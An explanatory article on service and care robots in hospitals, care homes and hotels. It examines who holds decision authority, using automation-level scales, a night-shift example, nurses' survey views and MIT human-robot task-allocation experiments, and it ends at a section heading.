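# Service robots that assist staff: human-in-the-loop design and who keeps the final decision

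## What service robots do at work and which decisions they raise

A service robot is a machine that does useful tasks for people outside manufacturing. It may carry meals, clean floors, help to lift a patient, monitor a ward at night or remind somebody to take a tablet. A service robot that works in nursing or social care is called a care robot. Japanese statistics also count bed and motion sensors as care robots, so the reported share of Japanese homes "with robots" can include homes that have only sensors.

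Hospitals, care homes, hotels and restaurants buy these machines largely because they cannot find enough staff. The buyers, and the governments behind some of them, usually give an assurance that the robot assists and a person decides. In October 2026, South Korea's health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong, described AI as "not meant to replace people, but to serve as an assistant" (Hwang, 2026, *Korea plans round-the-clock AI eldercare from 2028*). Nobody can test that assurance without knowing which decision it refers to. When a delivery robot works on a ward, the nurse chooses the patient and the robot's software chooses the route, so it is true both that a person decides and that the robot decides.

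### What already works and what is still on trial

Transport and logistics is the largest use of professional service robots, accounting for 117,500 of the almost 250,000 sold in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Hospitality came second, though most hospitality robots guide visitors, give information or carry a video screen for someone elsewhere. Cleaning came third. The federation, the industry's trade body, bases its figures on a sample of 238 suppliers, does not scale them up to the whole industry and discourages comparisons between annual reports. Its 2024 figure of more than 42,000 hospitality robots, from *service robots see global growth boom* (2025), therefore indicates the rough size of the market but can't be used to establish a trend.

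A typical restaurant robot is a set of shelves on wheels. Kitchen staff load it and enter a table number, the robot drives to the table, and a waiter or the diner takes the plates off. Hotels use a similar machine with a locking compartment to bring towels to rooms. Robots also routinely clean floors. SoftBank Robotics America (2026) reported over 100 floor-cleaning robots working daily in nearly 100 senior living communities in the United States, a modest figure, though it comes from a vendor.

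Care itself has been slower to adopt robots. *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert, 2026) describes the use of assistive robots in nursing as uneven and mostly limited to development projects and pilots, whether the robots transport medicines and laundry, support ward rounds or lift patients. Care workers clearly need help with lifting. In South Korea, 62 per cent of them report musculoskeletal pain, and 63 per cent of the workers in long-term care facilities are in their sixties or older, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage* (2026). But lifting a patient leaves a robot much less room for error than carrying a tray.

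A few places use many robots. The Straits Times' *'You don't feel so alone'* describes an eldercare centre in Beijing that has put 43 different robots to work since it opened in March 2026, including a stir-frying machine, a robot that carries trays to the dining area and three massage robots. The private operator said that every machine was in use and none was just for show. Officials said that about ten had gone back for modification after user feedback. Both accounts can be true, and a withdrawal rate of nearly a quarter within weeks probably reflects the current state of the technology.

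Some care providers already use companion robots routinely, while others are still testing them. The Shenzhen Nursing Home has used robots since 2019, and they now recite poems, lead tai chi and play chess with residents, according to Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?*. In Singapore, a care provider and a university planned a six-month study from February 2026 with around 70 older people in four centres, to see whether two small robots make quiet participants more sociable. The provider's chief operating officer said in The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* that the robots would not replace staff in supervision or decision-making. According to CBS News' *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients*, a day centre in San Jose has a robot, priced at up to $80,000, that plays music and runs trivia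 games for clients with dementia, and the robot's maker is also testing it with children in hospital.

Many of the newer companions run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In their review of this research, *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) found robots that converse fairly freely but do little physically. Few of the studies systematically report how the robots fail or how a caregiver should step in when the system is uncertain.

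Humanoids get a lot of attention but so far do few of the jobs. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) in 2025, and the federation says most current applications are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. In Japan, the care-home operator Charm Care has been experimenting with a humanoid since July 2026 and is investing ¥300 million in the robot's maker, according to the company release in APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). The Shenzhen home has a wheeled humanoid that delivers items to rooms and folds clothes. ICT&health (2026), a Dutch trade magazine, lists medicine carts, help with lifting and night rounds among the first tasks for humanoids, but adds that the machines remain fragile in unstructured surroundings. Care homes can be very unstructured, for example at bath time. ABC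 News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) called the helpful and lifelike robot for private homes "still mostly a pipe dream".

South Korea has the most explicit public timetable. On 6 October 2026 its health ministry presented a road map to the Cabinet, citing a projected shortage of 990,000 care workers by 2043. In 2027 the ministry will test monitoring in 400 households, using fire, gas and motion sensors, wearable devices and talking speakers that together track a person's routine and alert a caregiver when something looks wrong. A caregiver on the state's home programme typically visits once or twice a week for up to an hour, and if no one makes an emergency call, a person can go up to six hours without moving before anyone learns of a crisis. The trial also covers 12 care facilities, and the budget rises from 25.6 billion won in 2026 to 69.1 billion in 2027,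 according to Segye Ilbo's *AI가 그린 미래 복지… 24시간 건강 살피고 로봇이 돌봄케어*. Expansion through public care services should begin in 2028, and research on robots runs from 2028 to 2030. The ministry expects to bring mobile care robots into homes only after that, to provide company, monitor health and detect hazards. Seoul is separately moving a little earlier. Its welfare foundation announced AI and robots for six nursing homes in May, according to AsiaNews' *Robots and AI in S Korean nursing homes to address care crisis* (2026).

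### Four kinds of decision

Decision authority is the recognised power to decide what will be done, including the power to refuse or change what a machine proposes. Using a robot at work raises the question of who has the authority to decide how it moves, which task it does next, what it does to or for a care recipient (the patient, resident or disabled person it serves), and how many staff the workplace employs.

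Some robots choose their own movements within limits that people set beforehand. The machine that Friese and colleagues tested at the Charité hospital in Berlin is 175 cm tall and weighs 133 kg. When it meets an obstacle, it slows down, tries to steer round it and, if that fails, stops and waits. These choices come too fast and too often for a nurse to make. The robot's developers capped its speed at 1.4 km/h, a slow walking pace, after caregivers in earlier research had found slow approaches more comfortable and safer. Anyone nearby can press an emergency stop. With a teleoperated humanoid, a remote operator who may never have met the resident holds much of the authority over movement.

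Almost anyone can choose a robot's next task. In the Berlin test, the participant playing the nurse picked the room and the items in a smartphone app. When a hospital shares several robots among several wards, someone has to rank the wards. This will usually be a manager who writes priority rules, or the robot's manufacturer if nobody changes the default rules.

Decisions about care run from the trivial to the grave: whether to leave a bottle of water, whether to wake a sleeping man, whether to lift him. The care recipient has an obvious claim here, bedside staff have another, and the two can conflict. The Berlin robot does not hand anything over until the recipient confirms by voice or touchscreen, and when a recipient turned a drink down, the app recorded the delivery as not completed. (The "recipients" were nurses following a script, so the test shows that the robot can take a refusal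 and says little about how a confused or frightened patient would manage one.)

Staffing is the slowest of the four decisions. An owner or manager makes it, sometimes under a legal staffing ratio, which limits the number of care recipients per full-time-equivalent member of staff. Robots play no part in making the decision, but they can change how many staff are needed. Whether they do so in practice has to be checked against labour data. Staffing also affects the other three decisions, because a nurse alone with thirty residents has little time to refuse anything.

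The people who make a decision are not always the ones held responsible for it. By December 2026 the South Korean ministry had chosen contractors for its monitoring system but had not settled who is responsible if the system misses a crisis. *Korea's AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, lists the candidates as the developer, the service operator, the care workers, the institutions that train them and the local governments that oversee the project. The list covers nearly everyone who decides something, but it leaves out the care recipient and the robot.

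An assistive system informs, proposes or carries out a task while a person decides what is done. A decisional system's output settles the decision, either formally or because nobody departs from it in practice. Even a machine whose manual describes it as advisory becomes decisional on a ward where everyone always follows its advice. The same machine can be assistive for decisions about care and decisional for decisions about movement.

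### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when the machine cannot take a given step until a person has acted, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

The Berlin robot shows both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control. It cannot leave the loading area until the nurse has placed the items on its tray and pressed start, so she is in the loop for that step. Once it is moving, she is at most on the loop, and in the test, participants playing the nurse did paperwork while the robot drove. The Beijing massage robots are a purer case of on-the-loop control. A therapist at the centre said that one person can run three or four of them at once.

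The difference matters in practice when the person is busy or distracted. A machine that needs approval then stands still, and the patient waits for the drink, while a machine that is only supervised carries on even when it makes mistakes. An override is a person's act of refusing, changing or stopping what the machine proposes or does. It is easy when the person is in the loop, because doing nothing is enough. A person on the loop has to be paying attention at the right moment, and the therapist with four massage robots can give each only a quarter of her attention.

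### Ten steps and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a finer scale, with ten steps from full human control to full automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were studying how people operate remotely controlled underwater vehicles with the help of a computer. In the slightly revised form that later became standard, the steps are roughly as follows.

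1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto and then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
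10. It decides and acts alone and takes no account of the person.

A person is in the loop up to step 5. At step 6 the person is on the loop, and this is also true at step 7 if somebody can still undo what the machine has done. From step 8 upwards it is hard to call the arrangement supervision, because the supervisor may not know that anything has happened.

A single number describes most machines poorly because they do several things at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They also warned that automation changes human work rather than simply removing some of it, and can burden the operator with new coordination.

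Four machines of the kinds already described come out very differently on this split. The placings are rough.

| Machine | Gathering information | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin ward robot | High for obstacles, nil for patients' needs | Low | Low: the nurse sets the task, the recipient accepts or refuses | High: it drives, steers and stops alone |
| Bed sensor with an alarm | High | High: it separates turning over from getting up | Low: staff choose the response | Nil beyond the alarm |
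| Talking companion with a language model | High for speech, low for the rest | High for language | High over what it says next | Low beyond speech |
| Teleoperated humanoid | High: cameras and sensors | Low | Low | Low: a distant person steers |

The ward robot acts well but has almost no information about patients, while the bed sensor detects when a patient moves but cannot respond. A vendor could truthfully call either machine very autonomous or hardly autonomous at all, depending on the function being described. Buyers may overlook that if an integrator connects the sensor to the robot, the pair can be highly automated in gathering information, analysing it and acting on it. Deciding is then the only step left for a person, provided someone designed the system that way.

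### A resident gets up at three in the morning

Suppose a care home does this. The example is invented, but each of its parts exists. The one care worker covering the floor is changing a resident in room 4. In room 12, a bed sensor detects that a woman who has fallen before is sitting up. A mobile robot is taking linen down the corridor.

South Korean care workers now make rounds every two hours at night. If falls happen evenly through the night and nobody hears them, a resident who falls waits an average of one hour for help, and at most two. Even without a robot, a sensor cuts that wait to the time it takes someone to arrive, which is a strong reason to use one.

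When the robot moves, its software picks the route and avoids the laundry trolley, and nobody will dispute those decisions. But at its top speed, the Berlin robot takes about 77 seconds to travel a 30-metre corridor, and by then the woman may well be standing or on the floor. The developer who chose the speed limit, for good reasons, has therefore already decided much of what the robot can do for her. Somebody must also have decided whether it may enter a bedroom unasked.

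The ten-step scale can be applied to the decision whether the linen or room 12 comes first. At step 4 the worker's handset recommends sending the robot to room 12, but the robot doesn't move until she gives the order. At step 5 it leaves when she taps "yes". At step 6 it leaves after, say, fifteen seconds unless she cancels, and at step 7 it leaves at once and sends her a message. Because the worker's hands are full, the robot stays where it is under steps 4 and 5. Under steps 6 and 7 it goes, even on nights when the woman in room 12 has only reached for her glasses. Neither arrangement is safe in every case, and whoever configured the system months earlier made the choice between them.

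Another decision is how the robot should respond to the woman herself, who may simply want the toilet. It could switch on a light, play a recorded request to sit down and wait, open a video link to the care worker, or leave her alone. Asking her to wait is already an intervention, and if she is steady on her feet and of clear mind, she has every right to ignore it. If she has dementia and a healing hip, the care worker may see it differently. The maker or the manager made an earlier decision by setting the threshold at which the sensor raises an alarm. The software alerts staff only to movements that meet its criteria, which in effect settles that nobody need come for the rest. That is something like step 9 on the scale of Sheridan and Verplank, although everyone in the building would describe the device as an aid.

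Whether a worker can overrule the robot at three o'clock depends on a staffing decision made long before. In the two Korean accounts of the road map, Hwang wrote that sensors would reduce repetitive checks and help staff see who needs attention, whereas Segye Ilbo reported that they would take over the two-hourly rounds. That difference could mean one fewer worker on the night rota. If two workers are on the floor, one can walk to room 12 and overrule the robot, but a worker alone would have to leave a half-dressed man in room 4 to do it.

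### Where opinions part

People hold four views on who should make these decisions. The first is that staff should always have the final say, because they know the care recipient and are accountable for what happens. The second is that each decision should go to whoever makes it better, human or machine, and that a human veto is a drawback wherever it makes results worse. The third is that care recipients should decide, because their bodies and homes are at stake, and that the first two views overlook them. The fourth is that a human in the loop is often a formality, because a tired person approves whatever appears on the screen and takes the blame afterwards. The disagreement is as much about facts as principles. People disagree about whether staff can tell when a robot is wrong, whether a design can leave real decisions to people without overwhelming them with prompts, and whether robots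 support care staff or reduce their numbers. They also disagree about where the law draws the line between assisting and deciding, and which workplace rules, if any, let care workers say no to a robot and keep their jobs.

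## The view that staff should always have the last word

*The ICN Code of Ethics for Nurses* (International Council of Nurses, 2021) makes nurses responsible for seeing that care robots "support and do not replace human relationships". Many nurses, care workers and ethicists want a firmer rule that a robot should only ever be an aid under staff direction. In their view, it may fetch, lift, measure or remind, but a member of staff should decide what happens to the care recipient, and nobody should configure the robot to prevent staff from doing so. Some unions pursue the same end through contracts.

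The arguments for always giving staff the last word concern accountability, what staff notice and what care is. Supporters often combine these arguments, but they are better considered separately because they have different weak points.

### Accountability

In *Provision 4* of its 2025 code of ethics, the American Nurses Association treats technology as an adjunct to the nurse's knowledge and skill, and concludes that nurses remain accountable "even in instances of system or technology failure". If a robot hands a cup of tablets to the wrong patient, the nurse can't simply blame the robot.

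1. A nurse answers for what happens to her patient, even when a machine has failed.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for an action that she had no power to direct, approve or stop.
3. Therefore a nurse must have the power to direct, approve or stop whatever a robot does to or for her patient.

Some nurses reason this way. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on group discussions with intensive care nurses in Istanbul. One nurse said that if nurses followed a recommendation without question and the patient came to harm, they would be at fault and could not blame the AI. Another pointed out that a wrong decision has legal consequences, which a machine cannot bear.

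On these premises, however, a hospital can restore fairness either by giving the nurse power over the robot or by taking the blame itself when the robot errs. The American Nurses Association accepts that an institution sometimes shares the responsibility. Supporters can reply that accountability is more than liability, because a patient's family wants an explanation from somebody who was there and could have done something, not a letter from the manufacturer's insurer. That reply seems right when a robot has dropped a patient, but the need for an explanation is much less pressing when a robot has delivered lunch late.

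It also matters whether the nurse has the power to approve a robot's actions, which puts her in the loop, or only to stop them, which puts her on the loop. Nurses already delegate work to people, and the International Council of Nurses expects them to use professional judgement when they do. A nurse who asks an assistant to wash a patient does not approve each movement, but she is answerable for the decision to delegate. By the same reasoning, she could let a robot carry linen for an hour, provided she chose to send it and can call it back. Lifting a patient is harder to delegate this way, because a bad lift may be over before anyone can stop it.

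Staff who have the last word still can't decide arbitrarily. Under the American nursing code, a nurse must base her decision to accept or refuse an assignment on her knowledge and experience and on the risk to the patient. If the same standard applies to robots, as it presumably should, a nurse who overrides one has to give a reason.

The argument is weaker for staff outside registered nursing. Many care assistants belong to no regulated profession, although they do much of the work at the bedside. Waiters answer to their managers and to dissatisfied diners. Both groups still have a complaint if their employer blames them for a robot they could not stop, but that is an ordinary complaint about fair treatment at work and gives them no special claim to the final decision.

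### What staff notice

According to the argument from situational knowledge, staff should have the last word because whoever makes a decision should have the information relevant to it. What a person needs at a given moment often depends on whether she is afraid, in pain or behaving unlike herself. Staff at the bedside notice these things, but the robot does not detect them.

One of the Istanbul nurses said that on entering a room she could tell a great deal from the patient's facial expression, colour and behaviour. A colleague distrusted even the numbers on the monitor, and would check them and then reassess the patient before acting on any advice based on them. A nursing assistant in *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (2026) said outsiders miss that washing somebody involves privacy, walking with them carries a risk of falls, and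 feeding them means preventing choking. She knew how difficult the work is and still favoured robots, which she thought could help with much of it.

Some evidence comes from *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023), a review of 18 studies in which care homes tried out humanoid social robots with residents and staff. The robots could not match the attentiveness of human carers, and they sometimes added to the carers' work. The review covers studies published up to March 2022, so it predates newer companion robots that talk more fluently, though these may still miss signs of pain such as a wince.

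Both factual premises could stop being true, and the one about staff holds only for staff who are in the room. In the night-shift example, only the bed sensor detects the woman in room 12. Applied consistently, the argument implies that whoever has the relevant information at the time should decide. Staff will usually have that information when it concerns fear and pain, but often won't at three in the morning. Only experiments can show whether staff who have the information also catch the robot's mistakes.

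### Care as a relationship

Care ethicists object to the idea that care is a list of tasks that managers can share out between people and machines. The political theorist Joan Tronto, whose account Yuan and colleagues summarise, divides good care into four elements. Attentiveness means recognising what somebody needs. Responsibility means taking on the job of meeting that need. Competence means meeting it, not just intending to. Responsiveness means finding out how the person has received the care and what they need next.

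1. Good care is a relationship in which a carer does all four of these things for a particular person.
2. A robot can do some of the work, but it cannot take part in such a relationship.
3. If the robot's program settles what happens, the work comes apart from the relationship.
4. Therefore a carer who is in the relationship should direct the robot.

Feeding is the standard example. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, concede that an automated spoon might be convenient, but object that it would remove an occasion for close and caring contact. They report that other ethicists had raised the same objection even to floor-cleaning robots, since a human cleaner provides company for some older people. They also fear objectification, since a machine that lifts and moves people insensitively may make them feel like objects. The American Nurses Association, in *The Ethical Use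 of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022), shares the worry about the loss of touch and wants nurses to make sure that any time saved is spent caring for patients.

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's elements into a design method. The designer has to specify the setting, the practice (lifting, bathing, delivery), the people involved and the type of robot, and then ask how the robot would affect each of Tronto's elements. She replaces responsiveness with reciprocity, to stress that carer and patient respond to each other. The method can't be used to judge lifting robots in general, because the same machine can improve care on one ward and impair it on another. When she extended it to service robots, she required the designer to show first that the work counts as a care practice, which taking towels to a hotel room probably would not.

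The importance of a carer's relationship with a patient is weak support for giving staff the final decision. A nurse could approve every action of a robot from an office down the corridor and have no relationship with the patient, or she could sit and hold the patient's hand while a robot distributes linen without asking anybody. Care ethics therefore supports limits on which tasks robots take over better than it supports a rule about who decides. Its strongest case for staff authority comes from responsiveness, because a carer who sees a patient flinch has to be able to change what is happening, and so needs at least the power to stop the robot.

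Sharkey and Sharkey also offer only partial support for putting staff in charge. They recount how a woman found her husband close to tears in hospital because he had spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. The nurse told her not to worry, as staff would have changed the sheets. A robot wheelchair that took him to the toilet at his command would have served him better, and they suggest that some people might prefer a machine to a person for help with toileting or bathing. They also include the care recipient among those who might control the robot.

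### What staff would hand over and what they would keep

Four recent studies asked health workers what limits they would set on robots and AI. Sengul and colleagues ran seven online discussion groups between April and June 2026 with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The groups discussed five scenarios, including one in which an AI made a persuasive but wrong recommendation. For *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 general-ward nurses at one Singapore hospital for 60 to 90 minutes each, between October 2023 and June 2024. For *Clinicians' Perceptions and Potential Applications of Robotics for Task Automation*, Song, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 intensive care clinicians, seven of them nurses, at five hospitals in the south-eastern United States in 2023. The answers of these three groups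 compare roughly as follows.

| Who | Would hand over | Would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care nurses, Istanbul | Documentation, dose calculations, reminders, transport, heavy physical work | Giving medicines, touching patients, reassurance, the care of children |
| Ward nurses, Singapore | Lifting, turning and moving patients, fetching water, looking up information | Comforting touch, counselling, clinical judgement |
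| Intensive care clinicians, United States | Repositioning patients, simple procedures, glucose tests, call lights, deliveries, cleaning | Ventilator settings and other complex judgements |

All three groups would hand over carrying and fetching but keep clinical judgement. They differ over whether a robot should touch patients. The American clinicians named 78 tasks that a robot might help with, and 50 of them involved direct patient care. Several Istanbul nurses wanted no robot to touch a patient, and one would not let it into the room unless he was there. In the night-shift example, his rule would keep the robot in the corridor while the woman in room 12 got out of bed. The Istanbul groups also wanted help with heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on contact because the heaviest load a nurse moves is usually a patient. One Istanbul participant offered a compromise, equivalent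 to step 5 on the ten-step scale, in which the robot works alongside her but asks first and waits for a yes or no.

The fourth study is larger but shallower. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, recruited 298 people with experience in or ties to health care through an online panel, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of a robot that delivers supplies, one that helps patients into bed, one that measures vital signs and a wearable frame that helps people walk. Average overall ratings ran from about 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7. Participants expected the bed robot to be less useful than the delivery and monitoring robots, and many feared that it would drop somebody, although some thought a patient might find it more dignified than being handled by a person. The wearable frame did best even though it is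 strapped to the patient's body, so physical contact alone did not put participants off. It may matter more that the frame helps patients do something themselves. These differences were small, and the type of robot accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in ethical ratings.

Participants in Mexico and Chile liked the robots at least as much as the Americans did but were less inclined to use them. Their average intention to use one in the next year or two was below the midpoint of the scale. They often mentioned cost, which may explain the low ratings, since nurses have little reason to plan on using a robot their hospital won't buy.

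In their written answers, people in both groups insisted on human oversight and wanted carers to keep responsibility for decisions about patients' health. One noted, however, that a carer still has to watch a robot throughout as it helps a patient into bed, so the carer gains little time and might lose some on a busy ward. A nurse in Singapore likewise wondered whether a robot would help or create extra work. Giving staff the last word takes up working hours, and an employer who bought the robot to save those hours may not want to pay for them.

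### How much the opinions are worth

Most of these people were judging machines they had never worked with. Of the Istanbul nurses, 92 per cent had rarely or never used AI for problems on the unit. The Singapore nurses had seen demonstrations and small pilots, only one of the seven American nurses had come across a non-surgical robot in health care, and the online panel watched videos. Their answers are predictions that could be wrong in either direction. A nurse who wants a lifting robot may find it too slow to use, and one who would never leave a patient alone with a robot may change her mind after a month without problems. The Istanbul and Singapore nurses were also young, with average ages of about 28 and 26, so they cannot represent the South Korean care workers in their sixties who have back pain.

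Using a robot does not seem to remove every worry about it. Friese and colleagues report that nurses who tried out the Berlin ward robot found it easy to use and felt little discomfort around robots, but were still moderately concerned about jobs and the loss of human contact. The test was short and scripted, so it cannot show how longer use on the ward would affect their opinions.

Staff also have an interest in who gets the last word. They would hand over much of the work that injures or bores them and keep the work that defines their profession. One Singapore nurse said that if nurses relied on robots completely, the robots would take over their role. But job protection seems a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Job loss was among the least common themes in the answers to Londoño and colleagues. In the surveys pooled in *Opinions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among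 operating room nurses* (2025), 68 per cent of nurses wanted to work with robot nurses and only 28 per cent expected robots to replace them. Employers and manufacturers also have interests, which often conflict with those of staff.

These doubts most weaken the argument from situational knowledge, which depends on what robots and staff can detect. They matter less to the argument from accountability, because neither of its premises is about how well the robot performs. A nurse can assert both premises without any experience of the robot. She only has to know whom the hospital, the regulator and the family will hold to account. A more reliable robot would fail less often, but she would still have to answer for each failure.

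The argument could weaken if a hospital or manufacturer credibly took on the blame for a robot's errors, because the nurse would then lose much of her claim to control it, at least for routine tasks. Nursing leaders whom the American Nurses Association (2026) brought together in April listed unclear accountability and liability among the significant risks when AI influences care. Until someone takes on that blame, the nurse has good reason to expect that it will fall on her, and to want a way to stop the robot.

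## The view that whoever decides better should decide

Some people think each decision should go to whichever person or machine makes it better, because patients and guests depend on good decisions. On this view, staff should have a veto only where their vetoes improve the results. A nurse may want to be able to stop a robot because she will get the blame for its mistakes, but people who hold this view think what matters is whether she makes better decisions than the robot does.

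In 1951, before service robots existed, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, as a guide to dividing work between them. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) tested this principle on 26 people who shared a physical task with a robot, with control over position and force split in four ways. The results supported dividing the work by ability, although people's sense of autonomy became an issue when they handed control of position to the robot. Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* that engineers traditionally gave people the work that needs reasoning or adaptability and gave robots the repetitive, precise or hazardous work, but that better AI is blurring this line. If whoever decides better should decide, robots should make a larger share of the decisions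 as they improve.

### When a veto makes things worse

Some decisions, such as scheduling, are mostly arithmetic. When several people and robots share a few dozen jobs, with deadlines and with rooms that only one of them can use at a time, there are more possible schedules than anyone can compare in their head. A computer can find a nearly optimal one in seconds.

Asking a person also has a price. Suppose a delivery robot picks the wrong ward once in a hundred runs, each mistake wastes five minutes, and a nurse who has to approve every run catches four mistakes in five. (The figures are invented.) Her approvals save 0.01 × 0.8 × 300 seconds, or 2.4 seconds a run. If she needs ten seconds to look at the screen and tap "yes", the ward loses time by asking her, and it loses more if she sometimes refuses a run that was right. In general, a veto pays only if

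p × c × L > t + (1 − p) × f × G

where p is the chance that the robot is wrong, c is the share of its mistakes that the person catches, L is the harm a mistake does and t is the cost of asking. On the right-hand side, f is the share of good proposals that the person wrongly refuses, and G is the loss from each wrong refusal.

The same inequality favours a veto over lifting a patient, because L may then be a broken hip, which matters far more than ten seconds. The argument therefore doesn't support letting robots decide everything. It also depends on knowing how often the robot errs and how often staff catch the errors, which a hospital with a new robot does not yet know.

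Supporters can add that many workers don't want the extra decisions. The main evidence for this is an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose results surprised the people who ran it.

### The Lego experiment

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, set up a small imitation factory. Each team had a participant, a PR2 (a wheeled research robot) and an assistant played by a researcher. The team had to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Someone had to fetch each kit, which included checking that no part was missing, and then someone had to build it. The participant and the assistant could do either job, but the robot could only fetch, and took two minutes each time.

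Only one team member could use a fetching station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. Nobody could fetch one of the kits until another was complete. Each of the eight kits had three possible fetchers and two possible builders, so there were about 1.7 million ways to assign the work, not counting the order of the tasks.

The researchers recruited 24 people, with an average age of 27, by email and flyers around a university campus. Each worked under three arrangements. In one, the participant allocated all the tasks on a sheet of paper. In another, the participant chose only their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot allocated everything. Whoever allocated the tasks had the time each team member needed for each one, which the researchers had measured beforehand. The robot always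 chose the order of the tasks, so participants who allocated all of them still decided only who did each one. The researchers varied the sequence of the three arrangements so that practice would not favour any of them.

The average times, in seconds, were as follows. The totals are simple sums of the two averages.

| Who allocated the tasks | Allocating | Assembling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
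| The participant for their own tasks, the robot for the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

The robot saved 347 seconds compared with the participant, or nearly 40 per cent. It saved 285 of those seconds by making the plan faster and 62 because the plan was carried out faster. A team that reused one plan all week would therefore save only the 62 seconds on most days. Practice saved about as much, since assembly took 66 seconds less in the third round than in the first, regardless of who allocated the work. Participants allocated the whole team's work only once, so nobody knows how quickly they would have done it with practice.

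### How the scheduler balances the work

The robot used a scheduling program called Tercio. For any possible allocation, the program adds up the time each team member would need for their tasks and notes the heaviest load. It then looks for the allocation that makes the heaviest load as light as possible:

minimise, over all allocations, the largest value of Σ A(m, j) × C(m, j) for any member m

Here A(m, j) is 1 if member m gets task j and 0 otherwise, C(m, j) is the expected time for m to do it, and the sum runs over all tasks.

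Suppose a porter and a robot have to supply three wards. The porter needs 6, 4 and 3 minutes for wards A, B and C, and the robot needs 5, 6 and 4. If the robot takes ward A and the porter takes the other two, the robot works for 5 minutes and the porter for 7. Every other split leaves one of them with at least 9 minutes of work.

Tercio next puts the tasks in order by simulating the work. Before it commits to a task, it checks whether the team can still meet the remaining deadlines. It then tries the next-best allocation in the same way, and in the experiment it kept the best of 25 attempts. The calculation uses only durations and constraints. If the porter is the only person a frightened patient on ward A will talk to, that doesn't affect the schedule unless somebody has entered it.

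### What the participants preferred

In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, participants were most willing to work again with the robot that allocated everything, and least willing when they had to do all the allocating themselves. The researchers had expected people to like partial control best, full control less and no control least. One participant wrote that planning for three had been "a headache". Another liked that the team leader's ego could no longer influence the schedule.

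Some participants disagreed. One who preferred to allocate the tasks wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let a person who was bored or overwhelmed override it, an option the experiment did not offer.

The researchers concluded that people may care more about a smoothly working team than about controlling it, and advised designers to give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating teams. Yet the participants had not been told their times, and their preferences showed no significant relation to how long they had been idle. Full control also meant doing about five minutes of difficult paperwork under time pressure. Some participants may have preferred the robot because it spared them this chore, which is a good reason but a different one from wanting the team to work smoothly.

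Participants who chose their own tasks took on about 12 per cent more work than the robot would have given them. Participants also tended to have the robot fetch kits for them rather than for the assistant. The researchers suspected that these choices reflected the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own work will take, though inexperience with robots could also explain them. A nurse could make the same mistakes by taking on too much work and keeping the delivery robot busy with her own patients.

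In a second experiment, the robot was replaced by a human co-leader, who fetched kits at the robot's slow pace and pretended to draw up schedules with pen and paper while an experimenter ran Tercio out of sight. Participants felt that the human co-leader liked, understood and respected them more than the robot did. But giving the human more authority improved the ratings much less. Only two answers varied significantly with who had allocated the tasks: participants' satisfaction with the team's performance, and whether they thought the team had worked as fast as possible.

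The wish to hand over control was therefore clear only when the co-leader was a robot. Perhaps this was because the robot fetched slowly and couldn't build, so scheduling was its main use. If so, the preference might be weaker with a robot that was good at the physical work.

### What people lose when the robot allocates

Some of the same researchers later found a drawback. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017), 20 students did the same kind of work, each under just one of the three arrangements. After about 200 seconds, the experimenter stopped the team without warning and asked who was doing what. Each wrong or missing task counted as one mistake.

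Students whose robot had allocated all the work made an average of 2.13 mistakes about what the team was doing at that moment, compared with 0.67 for students who had picked their own tasks. The first group also averaged 7.88 mistakes about what the team had already done, compared with 3.38 for students who had allocated all the work themselves. The first group made these mistakes even though they had been free to study the schedule for three minutes beforehand. The groups had only about seven members each, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the result fits a long record of similar findings in aviation.

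This led the researchers to a more cautious rule than their earlier advice. A person should keep the main authority if they will probably have to step in, or if stepping in badly would have serious consequences. Otherwise the robot can have it. The rule is sensible, but hard to apply on a ward where a robot seldom needs help but the situation is serious when it does.

### Newer experiments favour a lighter kind of control

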